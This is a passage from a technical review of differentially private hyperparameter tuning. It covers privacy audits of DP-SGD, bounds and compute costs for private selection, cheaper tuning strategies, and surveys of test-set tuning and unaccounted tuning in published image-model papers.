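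DP-SGD might leak less than this artificial algorithm, so Xiang and colleagues audited it. In each round of an audit, a coin flip decides whether one extra record, the canary, goes into the training data. The whole search runs, and an attacker inspects the released run, including every noisy gradient, and guesses the result of the coin flip. If FP and FN are the rates of the two kinds of wrong guess, the true ε must be at least

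$$\ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FP}}{\mathrm{FN}} .$$

An attacker who is wrong 10% of the time in each direction shows that ε is at least 2.2.

The audits used increasingly strong attackers. The weakest attacker worked with ordinary training images and an ordinary validation score. A stronger one could also manipulate the score to favour models that revealed the canary. For the strongest, the training set was otherwise empty, so no other gradients could hide the canary. The results below use a canary whose gradient lies entirely in one known direction, which makes it easier to detect than a real image.

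| ε of one run | Ordinary data and score | Manipulated score | Empty training set | Bound from the Rényi analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54–0.88 | 0.52–1.11 | 1.17–1.19 | 1.86 |
| 2 | 0.99–1.41 | 0.91–1.19 | 2.09–2.36 | 3.59 |
| 4 | 1.91–2.13 | 1.74–1.99 | 4.28–4.68 | 6.79 |

With an empty training set, the attacker extracted more information than the ε of one run allows. The audit therefore confirms, for DP-SGD itself, that this ε alone is not a valid formal guarantee when the best of several runs is selected.

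Xiang and colleagues interpret the results on ordinary data as a sign that tuning adds little or no leakage in practice. This is weak evidence, because an audit detects only the leakage its attacker extracts. The attacker in these tests recovered about half to 90% of the ε that a single run already permits. An attack that misses so much of the leakage from one run can't show that tuning adds none.

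### A tighter bound for DP-SGD

Some of the gap comes from the bound itself. A single (ε, δ) pair is a crude summary of how well an attacker can tell two datasets apart. Xiang and colleagues use the whole curve of achievable error rates instead. For DP-SGD, this curve is close to that of a simple problem, deciding whether a number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. In that problem, an attacker with false-positive rate $a$ has a false-negative rate of at least

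$$G_\mu(a)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-a)-\mu\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the base run satisfies this guarantee, the total for the search is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\varepsilon+\max_{0\le a\le1}\,\ln\frac{\omega(1-a)}{\omega(G_\mu(a))},\qquad \omega(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[Kx^{K-1}\big].$$

The function ω is the same factor as in the derivation of 3ε. The first term is the ε of one run at a smaller δ, which equals the search's δ divided by the average number of runs.

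In one example, with μ = 1 and a geometric search averaging 100 runs, the second term is 3.3 under the finer description but would be 16.5 if the same base run were described by the pair (4.36, 10⁻⁵). The next table compares the new bound with the Rényi bound at δ = 10⁻⁵ for training on the full dataset at every step. The leakage column comes from an idealized audit, in which Xiang and colleagues replaced each training run with a draw from a normal distribution and simulated ten million rounds.

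| ε of one run | Average runs | Leakage found by the audit | New bound | Rényi bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1.17 | 1.55 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.19 | 2.06 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.27 | 2.54 | 3.09 |
| 4 | 21 | 3.93 | 5.70 | 6.80 |
| 4 | 100 | 4.32 | 7.40 | 9.30 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4.51 | 8.95 | 10.83 |

The new bound is 16–22% lower in these cases. Because total ε grows so slowly with the number of runs, even this modest reduction allows a much longer search, averaging 144 runs instead of 21 at about the same total ε. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 41.2% to 44.8% with base runs at ε = 1, and from 50.4% to 53.1% at ε = 4. Part of the rise may be luck, since a longer search has more chances to find an unusually good run.

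The bound works for any distribution of the number of runs, but the normal curve it relies on describes DP-SGD exactly only when every step uses the full dataset. With random batches, the curve is an approximation whose error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ training steps, so it suits long training runs, but a short run would need a more exact curve.

A gap remains between the new bound and the leakage measured in the audit. Xiang and colleagues suspect that their attacker used a suboptimal score. The score determines which run the search releases, and nobody knows which score causes the most leakage. In one test, reversing the order of some of the scores reduced the measured leakage from 2.21 to 2.01.

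### The price in computation

A small privacy overhead can require an enormous number of runs. Suppose a researcher wants a model at least as good as the median run, with a failure probability of one in a million. Without privacy, 20 runs are enough, because each has an even chance of success and 2²⁰ is about a million. Talwar analyses a hybrid that runs the random-stopping search several times and keeps the best result, which gives these choices for a base run at ε:

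| Method | Privacy cost | Average runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 20ε | 20 |
| Random stopping, three searches | 9ε | About 300 |
| Random stopping, two searches | 6ε | About 2,000 |
| Random stopping, one search | 3ε | About 1,000,000 |

Talwar proved that no general algorithm can do much better. If a search over $m$ settings uses at most cε of the privacy budget and fails with probability β, it needs at least roughly $m\,\beta^{-a/c}$ runs for some constant $a$. For a fixed $c$, the failure probability can therefore decrease only polynomially with the number of runs, whereas it decreases exponentially without privacy.

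The proof uses two datasets that differ in many records. On the first, good outputs are so rare that the search will probably never find one, and it often releases a poor model. Differential privacy limits how much the search's behaviour can differ between the two datasets, so it must sometimes release a poor model on the second as well, even though nearly every run there is good. Making those failures rarer requires either a larger ε or enough runs to find the rare good outputs on the first dataset.

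The trade-off matters at ordinary failure rates too. If one run in a hundred is good, a fixed search needs about 300 runs to find a good one with 95% probability. To reach the same probability with δ = 0, Liu and Talwar's geometric search needs an average of about 1,900 runs at 3ε. Papernot and Steinke's distribution with $r=0.5$ reduces the privacy loss to 2.5ε but needs about 16,000 runs. The logarithmic distribution, at 2ε, would need about 10³⁸ because most of its searches are very short and a few are extremely long, so the factor of 2 is realistic only for searches with a modest goal.

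Xiang and colleagues' better bound is consistent with Talwar's theorem because it uses a specific property of DP-SGD, while the theorem covers methods that must work for every private algorithm. Talwar leaves open whether other reasonable restrictions could reduce the privacy loss from tuning.

### Trying different privacy budgets

The methods so far assume one privacy bound for all runs, but a researcher may not know in advance how large an ε a useful model needs. She could start with a small ε and double it until the model is accurate enough. According to Ghazi and colleagues, the total privacy loss can then be up to four times the smallest sufficient ε. Part of the excess comes from the failed attempts, and part from overshooting on the last one.

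Their own algorithm takes a list of candidates with different budgets ε₁, ε₂ and so on. It draws a hidden random number $k$ from a geometric distribution with parameter $e^{-\varepsilon'}$ and keeps candidate $i$ with probability $e^{-\varepsilon_i k}$. It then runs the candidates it kept and releases the best result. If that result comes from candidate $i$, the search uses 2εᵢ + ε′ of the privacy budget, even if it also ran candidates with much larger budgets. For example, releasing a model from a run at ε = 1 uses 2 + ε′, even if the search also tried ε = 4.

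A guarantee like this, whose ε depends on the output, is called an *ex-post* guarantee. The researcher learns ε only after the search, so anyone who needs a fixed limit beforehand has to assume the largest εᵢ on the list.

A small ε′ also makes large values of $k$ more likely, and when $k$ is large the algorithm drops almost every candidate. The researcher can compensate by listing each candidate many times. If one run in a hundred is good and she wants a 95% chance of success, Ghazi and colleagues' formula gives about 15,000 copies of a candidate when ε′ equals the candidate's εᵢ. Halving ε′ raises that to about 590,000. These numbers are sufficient for the guarantee, but a real search may need fewer copies.

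Ghazi and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simpler task, estimating how many users had posted in each section of Reddit. With Laplace noise and a total budget of ε = 10, it produced 328 sufficiently precise estimates on average, compared with 280 for doubling. With Gaussian noise, it produced only 52 estimates on their largest synthetic dataset, compared with 174 for doubling. The algorithm may also do poorly in deep learning, because DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise too and needs the Rényi version of the guarantee, which has extra terms.

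### The best run and the best setting

Private selection finds a good run, which may not come from the setting with the highest average accuracy. Suppose setting A averages 66.5% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and setting B averages 66.0% with a standard deviation of 1.5. After 20 runs of each, the best score is likely to be about 67.4% for A and 68.8% for B. A hospital that wants to deploy the winning model may be right to choose B's lucky run, but if it wants a setting to reuse next year, it should choose A.

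To find a reliable setting, a researcher has to estimate how often each one succeeds. In private testing, a run succeeds if it meets some criterion, such as 66% accuracy. A private testing algorithm goes through the settings in order and stops at the first whose success probability reaches a threshold $p^*$. *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (Chaturvedi, Henzinger and Upadhyay, 2026) gives an algorithm that does this at any chosen total ε, no matter how many times it runs each setting.

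The algorithm has difficulty telling good settings from mediocre ones. It reliably accepts settings with a success rate above $p^*$ and rejects those below a lower threshold, but may do either in between. The gap between the thresholds depends on the ratio of each run's ε to the total. For example, for the tenth setting on the list, with $p^*=90\%$ and an overall failure probability of 10%, the lower threshold is about 1% if each run uses a tenth of the total ε. If each run uses a hundredth, the lower threshold rises to about 83%, but a total of ε = 8 then leaves only 0.08 for each training run.

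The number of runs is also a problem, since the formula suggests thousands per setting in the second case, ignoring a constant factor. Chaturvedi and colleagues proved that any private tester faces a similar loss of precision, and that their algorithm is close to the best possible. Given these limits, private testing is more plausible for small statistical models than for neural networks.

### What the smaller budget could cost in accuracy

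If tuning doubles ε, a researcher with a total budget of 8 has to train each model at ε = 4. When Bao and Bindschaedler repeatedly trained CIFAR-10 models from scratch, mean accuracy was 66.6% at ε = 8 and 60.2% at ε = 4, a difference of 6.4 points. For Xiang and colleagues' tuned CIFAR-10 models, base runs had 53.1% accuracy at ε = 4 and 48.6% at ε = 2, a difference of 4.5 points.

This comparison only illustrates how much accuracy private tuning might lose, because Bao and Bindschaedler didn't run a private search. The true overhead depends on the number of runs and the accounting method. Under Xiang and colleagues' bound, an average of 21 base runs at ε = 4 would give a total ε of 5.70, so the base runs could use a larger ε within a budget of 8. A fair comparison would also subtract the accuracy that tuning gains. For pretrained models the loss could be negligible, since Bao and Bindschaedler's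 fine-tuned models were almost equally accurate at both budgets.

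## Ways to tune with fewer or cheaper private runs

Private selection still needs many training runs, and each must use a smaller ε than it could if it were the only run. Researchers can reduce this burden by choosing settings on public data, tuning fewer settings, or using trial runs that need much less compute or privacy budget than the final one.

The savings from cheap trials are easiest to see in Gaussian differential privacy, which states a guarantee as μ, the distance between the two normal distributions in Xiang and colleagues' bound. A smaller μ means stronger privacy, and each μ corresponds to an ε for any chosen δ. If several algorithms use the same data, their total is

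$$\mu_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2+\dots+\mu_k^2}.$$

Ten trial runs at the same μ as the final run multiply the total μ by √11, or about 3.3, compared with the final run alone. Ten trials at a tenth of that μ raise the total by only 5%, but they are very noisy and may lead to choosing the wrong setting.

### Settings from public or simulated data

Settings chosen on public data cost the private records nothing, but they may not suit them.

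Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy*, tested this on models that keep adjusting to the unlabelled images they receive after deployment. Those images are the private data, so each adjustment clips the gradients and adds noise. The test images came from ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and fog. The researchers chose the learning rate and clipping norm on either ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C for two adaptation methods, Tent and SAR.

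| ε of one run | Tent, tuned on ImageNet-C | Tent, tuned on ImageNet-R | SAR, tuned on ImageNet-C | SAR, tuned on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62.9% | 62.9% | 59.6% | 58.3% |
| 10 | 62.1% | 60.7% | 59.4% | 58.3% |
| 5 | 60.8% | 41.0% | 59.0% | 58.1% |
| 1 | 58.5% | 56.3% | 57.4% | 53.7% |

In most cases the borrowed settings lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points. But at ε = 5, Tent with the borrowed settings scored 14 points below the original model, which reached 55.0% without any adaptation. A learning rate slightly too high for the new images could explain this. In a separate grid for Tent at ε = 10, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.05 at a clipping norm of 1 cut accuracy from 60.0% to 8.3%. A researcher who tunes only on public data may discover such a failure only after spending the privacy budget.

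The table also overstates the benefit of tuning on ImageNet-C, because its ε doesn't include the privacy loss from the search. If private selection doubled ε, a total budget of 10 would leave ε = 5 for each run. Tent would then score about 60.8% with settings chosen on ImageNet-C, almost the same as the 60.7% it reached at ε = 10 with borrowed settings.

Using published defaults also avoids a private search. *A New Linear Scaling Rule for Private Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2024) fixes most design choices in advance, including full-dataset batches, a momentum of 0.9 and a clipping norm of 1. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.1, starting the classifier's weights at zero instead of at random raised accuracy by 6.8 points, to 71.7%. A tighter privacy accountant added 3.2 points, while a clipping norm of 1 gained only 0.5 points over a much smaller one. Later users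 can copy the zero weights and the tighter accountant, the two choices that helped most, without looking at their own data. The clipping norm is a less certain default, since Rehn and colleagues found that the best value changes with the model and the privacy level.

Training on simulated data can remove the need for a private hyperparameter search. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) presents PrivTab, a model trained on millions of simulated tables. Given a private table, PrivTab computes a noisy summary in one pass and makes all its predictions from that summary. The user chooses a privacy level but has no learning rate or clipping norm to tune.

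On 33 real datasets, PrivTab beat private logistic regression and a small private neural network at moderate to strong privacy (μ below 0.6, or ε below about 2.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵). The neural network caught up at weaker privacy, and PrivTab's lead over it shrank on larger datasets. PrivTab handles only classification, and its guarantee assumes that each person contributes one row.

### Fewer settings to choose

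Automatic clipping removes the clipping norm by rescaling every example's gradient to the same length:

$$\bar g_i=\frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert_2}.$$

Rescaling lengthens the small gradients of examples the model already classifies well, giving them as much influence as the examples it gets wrong. This may be one reason automatic clipping did worse than a tuned clipping norm on Rehn and colleagues' harder problems.

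Adaptive optimizers such as Adam make the learning rate less sensitive to the scale of the gradients. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its recent gradients were, so multiplying all the gradients and their noise by a constant barely changes the step. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar effect from raising the batch size from 125 to 1,000 at a fixed noise multiplier. DP-SGD's gradient estimate shrank to about an eighth of its size, while the size of the private Adam update hardly changed.

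In *The Role of Adaptive Optimizers for Honest Private Hyperparameter Selection*, Mohapatra, Sasy and colleagues (2022) study what they call honest selection, in which the stated privacy budget covers the search. They found that ordinary composition often beats more advanced tools. The formula for μ suggests why this can happen in short searches. Four equal runs have twice the μ of one, which is comparable to the twofold or threefold overhead that private selection can have. Removing a setting from the search can therefore make it short enough for ordinary composition to be the better choice.

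Adam doesn't remove the need to tune, however. Alrawajfeh and colleagues trained both their baselines with a private version of Adam and still found that no single learning rate was reliable across datasets.

Liu and Bu (2025), in *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy*, try to remove the need to tune the learning rate as well, by combining per-example normalization with methods that set the learning rate automatically during training. They argue that a private search may reduce accuracy because it leaves less privacy budget for training, which then requires more noise. An automatic rule also uses privacy budget if it uses the private data, for example to check whether the loss is falling.

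### Trials on a random part of the data

A trial run takes less computation and reveals less if it uses only some of the records. Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, propose this procedure:

1. Put each record into a tuning set with a fixed probability, such as 10%.
2. Run private selection on the tuning set.
3. Multiply the winning learning rate by $n/m$, where $m$ is the size of the tuning set and $n$ is the size of the final training set.
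4. Train once, either on the remaining records or on all of them.

The third step keeps the noise in each update the same. With learning rate η, clipping norm C, noise multiplier σ and sampling rate q, the noise in one update on a tuning set of m records has standard deviation ησC/(qm). Moving to n records at the same sampling rate divides the noise by n/m, and the larger learning rate multiplies it by the same factor. The clipping norm, noise multiplier and number of steps don't change, so each trial has the same ε as the final run.

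The search loses less privacy because most records never enter it, and an attacker doesn't know which ones did. It also takes less computation. An average of 15 runs on a tenth of the data, followed by one run on all of it, needs as many gradient calculations as 2.5 full runs. The ordinary search averages 15 full runs, which takes six times as many calculations. With an average of 45 runs, the ordinary search takes about eight times as many. In Koskela and Kulkarni's experiments on several standard datasets, the method consistently gave a better trade-off between accuracy and privacy than Papernot and Steinke's search on the full data.

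Tuning the batch size or the number of steps takes more care, because these settings change ε. Koskela and Kulkarni first calculate the noise multiplier that meets a common target ε for each combination of settings. Their analysis then uses the largest Rényi loss among the combinations at each order.

The scaling rule was derived for DP-SGD and doesn't suit every optimizer. With Adam, Koskela and Kulkarni got better results by leaving the learning rate unchanged. Trial models trained on a tenth of the records may also learn too little to show which setting is best, because the noise in the average gradient is ten times as large.

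### Trials at a small ε

Panda and colleagues keep all the records in each trial but add much more noise. They search over a single number, $r=\eta T$, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, which roughly describes how far training can move the model. A larger ε allows less noise, so the model can safely take larger or more numerous steps. Panda and colleagues assume that the best $r$ rises along a straight line as the privacy budget grows:

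1. Train $n$ models at a small μ₁ with random values of $r$, and keep the best value, $r_1$.
2. Do the same at a slightly larger μ₂ to get $r_2$.
3. Draw a line through the two points and read off $r$ for the final run's budget, $\mu_f$.
4. Split $r$ into a learning rate and a number of steps, and train the final model.

The total for the training runs is

$$\mu_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{n\mu_1^2+n\mu_2^2+\mu_f^2}.$$

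Suppose a researcher has a total budget of μ = 1 and runs three trials at μ = 0.1 and three at μ = 0.2. The final run can still use μ = 0.92. If the best values are $r_1=10$ and $r_2=20$, the line gives $r\approx92$, which could mean 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.92.

Extrapolating this far also magnifies errors. If noise in the second set of trials makes 22 look best instead of 20, the line gives $r\approx109$, so a 10% error in one trial result becomes an 18% error in the final setting.

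The formula counts only the training runs, not the comparison between trials. The printed algorithm compares trials by their scores on the training set, with no noise added.

When Panda and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models from scratch, their method clearly beat a single run with random settings and came close to a full grid search whose privacy loss they didn't count. On ImageNet, they matched or beat two earlier results at ε above 0.5, even though the earlier papers had left tuning out of their privacy budgets. The models in those papers were pretrained on a different, proprietary image collection, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tuning method.

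The theory behind the rule assumes a loss function much simpler than a neural network's, so the straight line is a rule of thumb. Panda and colleagues report that the method fails at small ε on hard datasets such as ImageNet, because trials that use little enough privacy to fit the budget provide no information about which settings work.

### Using early results to guide the search

Ordinary tuning software uses early scores to focus on promising settings, but standard private selection doesn't allow this. Choosing settings this way reveals more about the data, because each new choice depends on it.

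DP-HyPO, a method from 2023, limits how strongly early results can influence later choices of hyperparameters. The probability of drawing any setting must stay between $c$ and $C'$ times its starting value, so one record can change the probability of a draw by a factor of at most $C'/c$. With a narrow range, little information leaks, but early results barely guide the search. If the range runs from half to double the starting probability, the factor is 4, which corresponds to an ε of ln 4 ≈ 1.4. That is more than the privacy budget of a run at ε = 1.

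DP-GIBO, from 2025, uses local Bayesian optimization. It builds a statistical model of performance near the current settings, estimates which direction would improve performance, and moves that way with added noise. It doesn't have to cover the whole search space, which helps when there are many settings to tune. But it can get stuck at settings that are better than those nearby but not the best overall. It may also have no useful direction if it starts where every run fails, as several of Li and colleagues' combinations did.

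Both approaches depend on early runs being informative. With only five or ten noisy runs, a researcher has little to guide the next choice and may do better searching adaptively on public data.

### Tuning a small model for a large one

Training a large model even once takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to tune a small version and reuse its settings. In non-private training, maximal update parametrization (μP) makes this possible for models of different widths. (This μ is unrelated to the privacy parameter.) It scales the initial weights and each layer's learning rate so that the best base learning rate stays about the same as the layers get wider.

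Wang and colleagues showed that μP fails under DP-SGD. Clipping keeps the size of the gradient signal constant, but the noise fills the whole weight matrix, so its strongest effect in any one direction grows with the matrix. For a layer with $n_{l-1}$ inputs and $n_l$ outputs, that effect is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma}{B}\left(\sqrt{n_l}+\sqrt{n_{l-1}}\right),$$

where $B$ is the batch size. Lowering the learning rate to control the noise also shrinks the signal, so wide models learn too slowly. Their solution, DP-μP, gives the small model extra noise and adjusts each layer's clipping so that the ratio of noise to signal is the same in both models.

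In the worked example, the large model is a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 with hidden layers 8,192 units wide, trained at ε = 2, which requires a noise multiplier of about 1. The small model has hidden layers 128 units wide and a noise multiplier of 6.91. If the best learning rate for the small model is 1, the large model's learning rates should be 25.28 in the first layer, 0.86 in the three middle layers and 0.13 in the last.

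Experiments with the same type of network support the rule. As the width grew from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate fell by a factor of 5.7 for ordinary DP-SGD and rose by a factor of only 1.6 for DP-μP. At the largest width, accuracy was 41.8% with DP-μP and 41.2% without it. Wang and colleagues tuned both methods at that width, by test accuracy, so the comparison shows only that the new scaling didn't reduce the accuracy a search could reach, and doesn't measure the result of transferring a learning rate.

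Tuning a smaller version of a model can save substantial computation. For a language model with 788 million parameters, tuning a version with 76 million cut the theoretical computation by 90% and the time per run from about 30 minutes to 11.

The stated ε = 2 covers only the large model's training. If the small models train on the same private data, their runs and the comparison between them add to the total privacy loss. The runs add fairly little, though, because they use more noise. A run's μ is roughly inversely proportional to its noise multiplier, so each small run in the worked example has about a seventh of the large run's μ. Ten of them would raise the total μ by about 10%, not counting the privacy loss from comparing their scores.

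DP-μP transfers settings across widths and batch sizes, but not yet across depths, because noise accumulates from layer to layer. It also assumes that noise dominates the signal, so very large batches need a different scaling rule.

### A complete budget for four learning rates

Alrawajfeh and colleagues included tuning in the budget of the two baselines they compared with PrivTab. They used Bayesian optimization on eight other datasets to guide the broad settings, and fixed everything except the learning rate. For each new dataset, they chose the learning rate privately from four values. With a total of μ = 0.4, or ε ≈ 1.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the procedure works as follows:

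1. Set aside 20% of the rows for testing and 13% for validation, leaving 67% for the trial runs.
2. Reserve half of μ, or 0.2, for choosing the learning rate. Split equally, this gives each of the four candidates 0.2/√4 = 0.1.
3. Train each candidate on the 67% at μ = 0.1, then measure its average loss on the 13% with enough noise for μ = 0.1. By parallel composition, the two costs don't add up.
4. Retrain with the winning learning rate on the combined 80%, using the rest of the budget.

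The final run gets

$$\mu_{\text{train}}=\sqrt{0.4^2-0.2^2}\approx0.35 .$$

Reserving half of μ therefore lowers the final run's μ by only 13%. But the trial runs' μ is less than a third of the final run's, so they train with roughly 3.5 times as much noise, and the learning rate that works best in them may not suit the final run.

The validation scores can be even less reliable. In a table of 1,000 rows, 128 are used for validation. Each row's loss is capped at 5, so one row can change the average loss by 5/128 ≈ 0.04. At μ = 0.1, Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of 0.39. Assigning equal probabilities to two classes gives a loss of only 0.69, so this noise could hide most differences between learning rates. With 100,000 rows, the standard deviation falls to 0.004. Poor choices of learning rate on small tables may partly explain why PrivTab's lead over the neural network was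 largest there.

The main benchmark's privacy budget still omits one step, in which Alrawajfeh and colleagues standardized the columns with exact statistics from the private rows. When they counted this step toward the total of μ = 0.4 in a separate test on five datasets, PrivTab still ranked first.

### The cost of fourteen runs on 750,000 images

In Li and colleagues' test-time adaptation, scoring the models costs almost nothing, and the budget goes on training them. They estimate the cost of trying 14 combinations at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. One image can change accuracy on 750,000 images by about 0.0000013, which they round up to 0.000002. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one percentage point, or 0.01, to a published accuracy then costs

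$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{0.000002\,\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/10^{-6})}}{0.01}\approx0.0011 .$$

All 14 scores together add about 0.015 to ε by basic composition. Noise of one percentage point may be too much to tell the combinations apart, since ten of the 14 in the grid for Tent at ε = 10 scored between 58.2% and 62.1%. Reducing the noise to 0.1 points would still add only about 0.15 in total.

The 14 training runs use far more of the privacy budget. Each has μ ≈ 0.23, so together they have μ ≈ 0.87, which corresponds to ε ≈ 4.2. Li and colleagues point out that private selection could lower ε to as little as 2 or 3.

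Applying Alrawajfeh and colleagues' split to this search would keep the total at ε = 1, but each trial would get only 13% of the total μ and need about 7.5 times as much noise as a single run at the full budget. Tent gained only 3.5 points from adaptation at ε = 1, so trials that much noisier might show no useful differences between settings.

Measuring accuracy also requires correct labels for the private images, and test-time adaptation is meant for cases where those labels are missing. A researcher without them would have to tune on labelled public images and risk choosing settings that don't transfer.

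## How common the practice has been in published work

Both faults occur in leading work on private image models, but the available counts are too small and selective to give a rate for the whole field. Gong and colleagues found test-set tuning in the original evaluations of five of twelve image-synthesis methods. Bao and Bindschaedler tried to reproduce eleven image-classification papers and found that none counted the hyperparameter search in the privacy budget.

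### Test-set tuning in image synthesis

For each of the twelve methods in their benchmark, Gong and colleagues recorded how the original researchers chose which version of the classifier trained on synthetic images to score:

| How the original researchers scored the classifier | Methods | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Best version on the real test set | PE, GS-WGAN, DP-LoRA, DP-FETA, PrivImage | 5 |
| Version after a preset number of epochs | DP-MERF, DP-NTK, DP-Kernel | 3 |
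| Best version on synthetic images | DPDM, DP-LDM | 2 |
| Unknown, because there is no public code | DP-GAN, PDP-Diffusion | 2 |

Gong and colleagues apparently relied more on code than on the papers' descriptions, since they left the two methods without public code unclassified. Someone who reads only a paper may be unable to tell whether its scores involved test-set tuning.

Half of the ten methods with a known protocol used the test set. With only ten methods, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 81% even if the sample were random. This sample wasn't random, because Gong and colleagues chose methods they considered state of the art.

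Five could also be an undercount. Stopping at a preset epoch involves no selection if the researcher fixed the number in advance, but they may have chosen it after seeing test scores in earlier experiments. This might be why Gong and colleagues don't list preset epochs among the protocols that avoid bias, though they give no reason.

Test-set tuning was common among the strongest methods. When Gong and colleagues evaluated all twelve methods with a noisy validation set, one of the five test-tuned methods came first on six of the seven datasets at ε = 1. Choosing classifiers on the test set can't explain those wins, because classifiers weren't chosen that way in this comparison.

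The tally covers only the choice of classifier. It does not cover how researchers chose learning rates or clipping norms for the generators, or test-set tuning in papers that train classifiers directly with DP-SGD.

### Eleven reproduced techniques

Bao and Bindschaedler searched the literature from 2020 onwards for papers that explicitly claimed state-of-the-art results, used DP-SGD and worked mainly with images. They picked eleven that they regarded as representative and promising, and whose methods were easy to implement or had public code. One of the eleven, DP-Mix, is Bao's own method.

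In the original settings, all eleven gave results that Bao and Bindschaedler considered consistent with the published ones. On new datasets, network architectures or privacy levels, only seven fully delivered the claimed improvements. Each of the other four fell short in at least one comparison:

| Method | Comparison | With the method | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed ghost clipping | Vision transformer on CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | 95.05% | 97.34% with ordinary clipping |
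| Automatic clipping | MNIST | 98.14% | 98.15% with ordinary clipping |
| ScaleNorm, an extra normalization layer | CIFAR-10 network with reordered layers, ε = 8 | 72.95% | 74.07% without the extra layer |
| Fine-tuning only the first and last layers | EuroSAT satellite images | 93.74% | 95.75% when fine-tuning the whole model |

Among the papers that disappointed, Bao and Bindschaedler found some that lacked ablation studies (experiments that remove one component at a time), tested a narrow set of tasks or reported results from a single run. By their grading, four of the eleven papers didn't report multiple runs.

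The count of seven involves some judgement. It includes a method by Luo and colleagues that fine-tunes a small subset of a pretrained model's parameters. The method's gain over the baseline on CIFAR-10 was not statistically significant. On Caltech 256, a set of photographs in 257 categories, it reached 42.6% accuracy, while fine-tuning only the last layer reached 80.7%.

A method can fail in a new setting because its original gain was luck, because the technique suits only one kind of network, or because the original baseline was weak. The figure of seven out of eleven therefore does not measure test-set tuning.

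Reproducing a result doesn't rule out test-set tuning either. The reruns used new random noise, so their agreement with the published scores suggests those scores didn't come mainly from lucky runs. But if a researcher chose settings that happen to suit the CIFAR-10 test images, those settings will do well on the same images again.

Some reruns also matched the published results only loosely. For a method by Dörmann and colleagues that combines large batches with heavy noise, the reruns averaged 68.9% at ε = 7.42, against a published 70.1%. Bao and Bindschaedler used the official code, so a change of software doesn't explain the gap. Their standard deviation was 1.62 points, compared with the published 0.20, so the 1.2-point difference could easily be chance.

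### How often papers leave tuning out of ε

The same study provides clearer evidence on unaccounted tuning, since none of the eleven papers counted its hyperparameter search toward the privacy budget. If the eleven were a random sample of similar papers, the share that does count it could still be as high as about 24% (at 95% confidence). The selection of papers could also bias the result, because counting the search lowers accuracy at a given ε, so researchers who do it are less likely to claim a record and qualify for the study.

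Bao and Bindschaedler also graded each paper on whether it "accounts for hyperparameter search", and gave three of the eleven a tick: De and colleagues' method, DP-Mix, and a method by Tang and colleagues that pretrains on randomly generated images. This item combines fair comparison, separate validation and test sets, and the privacy cost of the search, so the grades don't show how many papers tuned on test data. A tick also can't mean that a paper included the search in ε, because none of the eleven did.

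Other researchers describe the same habit without measuring how often it occurs. Papernot and Steinke called it common practice in 2021, and Mohapatra and colleagues' term "honest" selection implies that much other work leaves out the privacy loss from tuning.

These statements come from people who work on the problem, some of whom were proposing a solution, so they have a reason to stress how widespread it is. But the statements are consistent with the count of zero in eleven, which includes one of Bao's own papers.

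Similar problems exist well beyond private training. Bao and Bindschaedler cite Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 work on the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science, which highlights data leakage as a particular problem. Leakage is broader than test-set tuning, because information about the test data can reach a model in other ways, such as through duplicate records in the training and test sets. Evidence that leakage is widespread makes test-set tuning in private training less surprising, but it isn't a measure of how often such tuning happens.

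### What individual papers did

The two faults don't always occur together. According to Mokhtari and colleagues, De and colleagues' 2022 paper on private image classification measured the combined gain from its main techniques on a validation set, which is sound practice for estimating accuracy. But it is one of the eleven papers that didn't count the privacy loss from their hyperparameter search.

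A more recent example is *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026), which tries to raise accuracy for whichever group of people or images the model classifies worst. They chose hyperparameters by worst-group accuracy on a validation set that they used for nothing else, and stated that their ε = 1 excludes the privacy loss from this search.

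The table adds some of the papers from earlier sections. It illustrates the range of practice and isn't a survey.

| Work | Data used to compare settings | Is the search part of the stated budget? |
|---|---|---|
| De and colleagues (2022) | Validation set, at least for the main techniques | No |
| Panda and colleagues (2024) | Training set | The training runs are, but the comparison isn't |
| Cairney-Leeming and colleagues | Validation set | No |
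| Wang and colleagues (2026) | Test set, for their widest networks | No |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | The test benchmark or a different set of public images | No, but they estimate its cost separately |
| Alrawajfeh and colleagues (2026) | Validation set, with noise | Yes, for their baselines' learning rates |

Many papers don't give enough detail to show whether they tuned on test data. For example, Mokhtari and colleagues searched over clipping norms from 0.001 to 10 for their baselines, but don't specify which data they used to compare them or whether ε accounts for the search. This omission is not evidence that they used the test set.

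### Reasons for the practice

Benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 come split into training and test images, with no validation set. Researchers tend to keep the standard split so that their results are comparable with earlier ones. Bao and Bindschaedler recommend separate validation and test sets but also use CIFAR-10's standard split, as most papers do.

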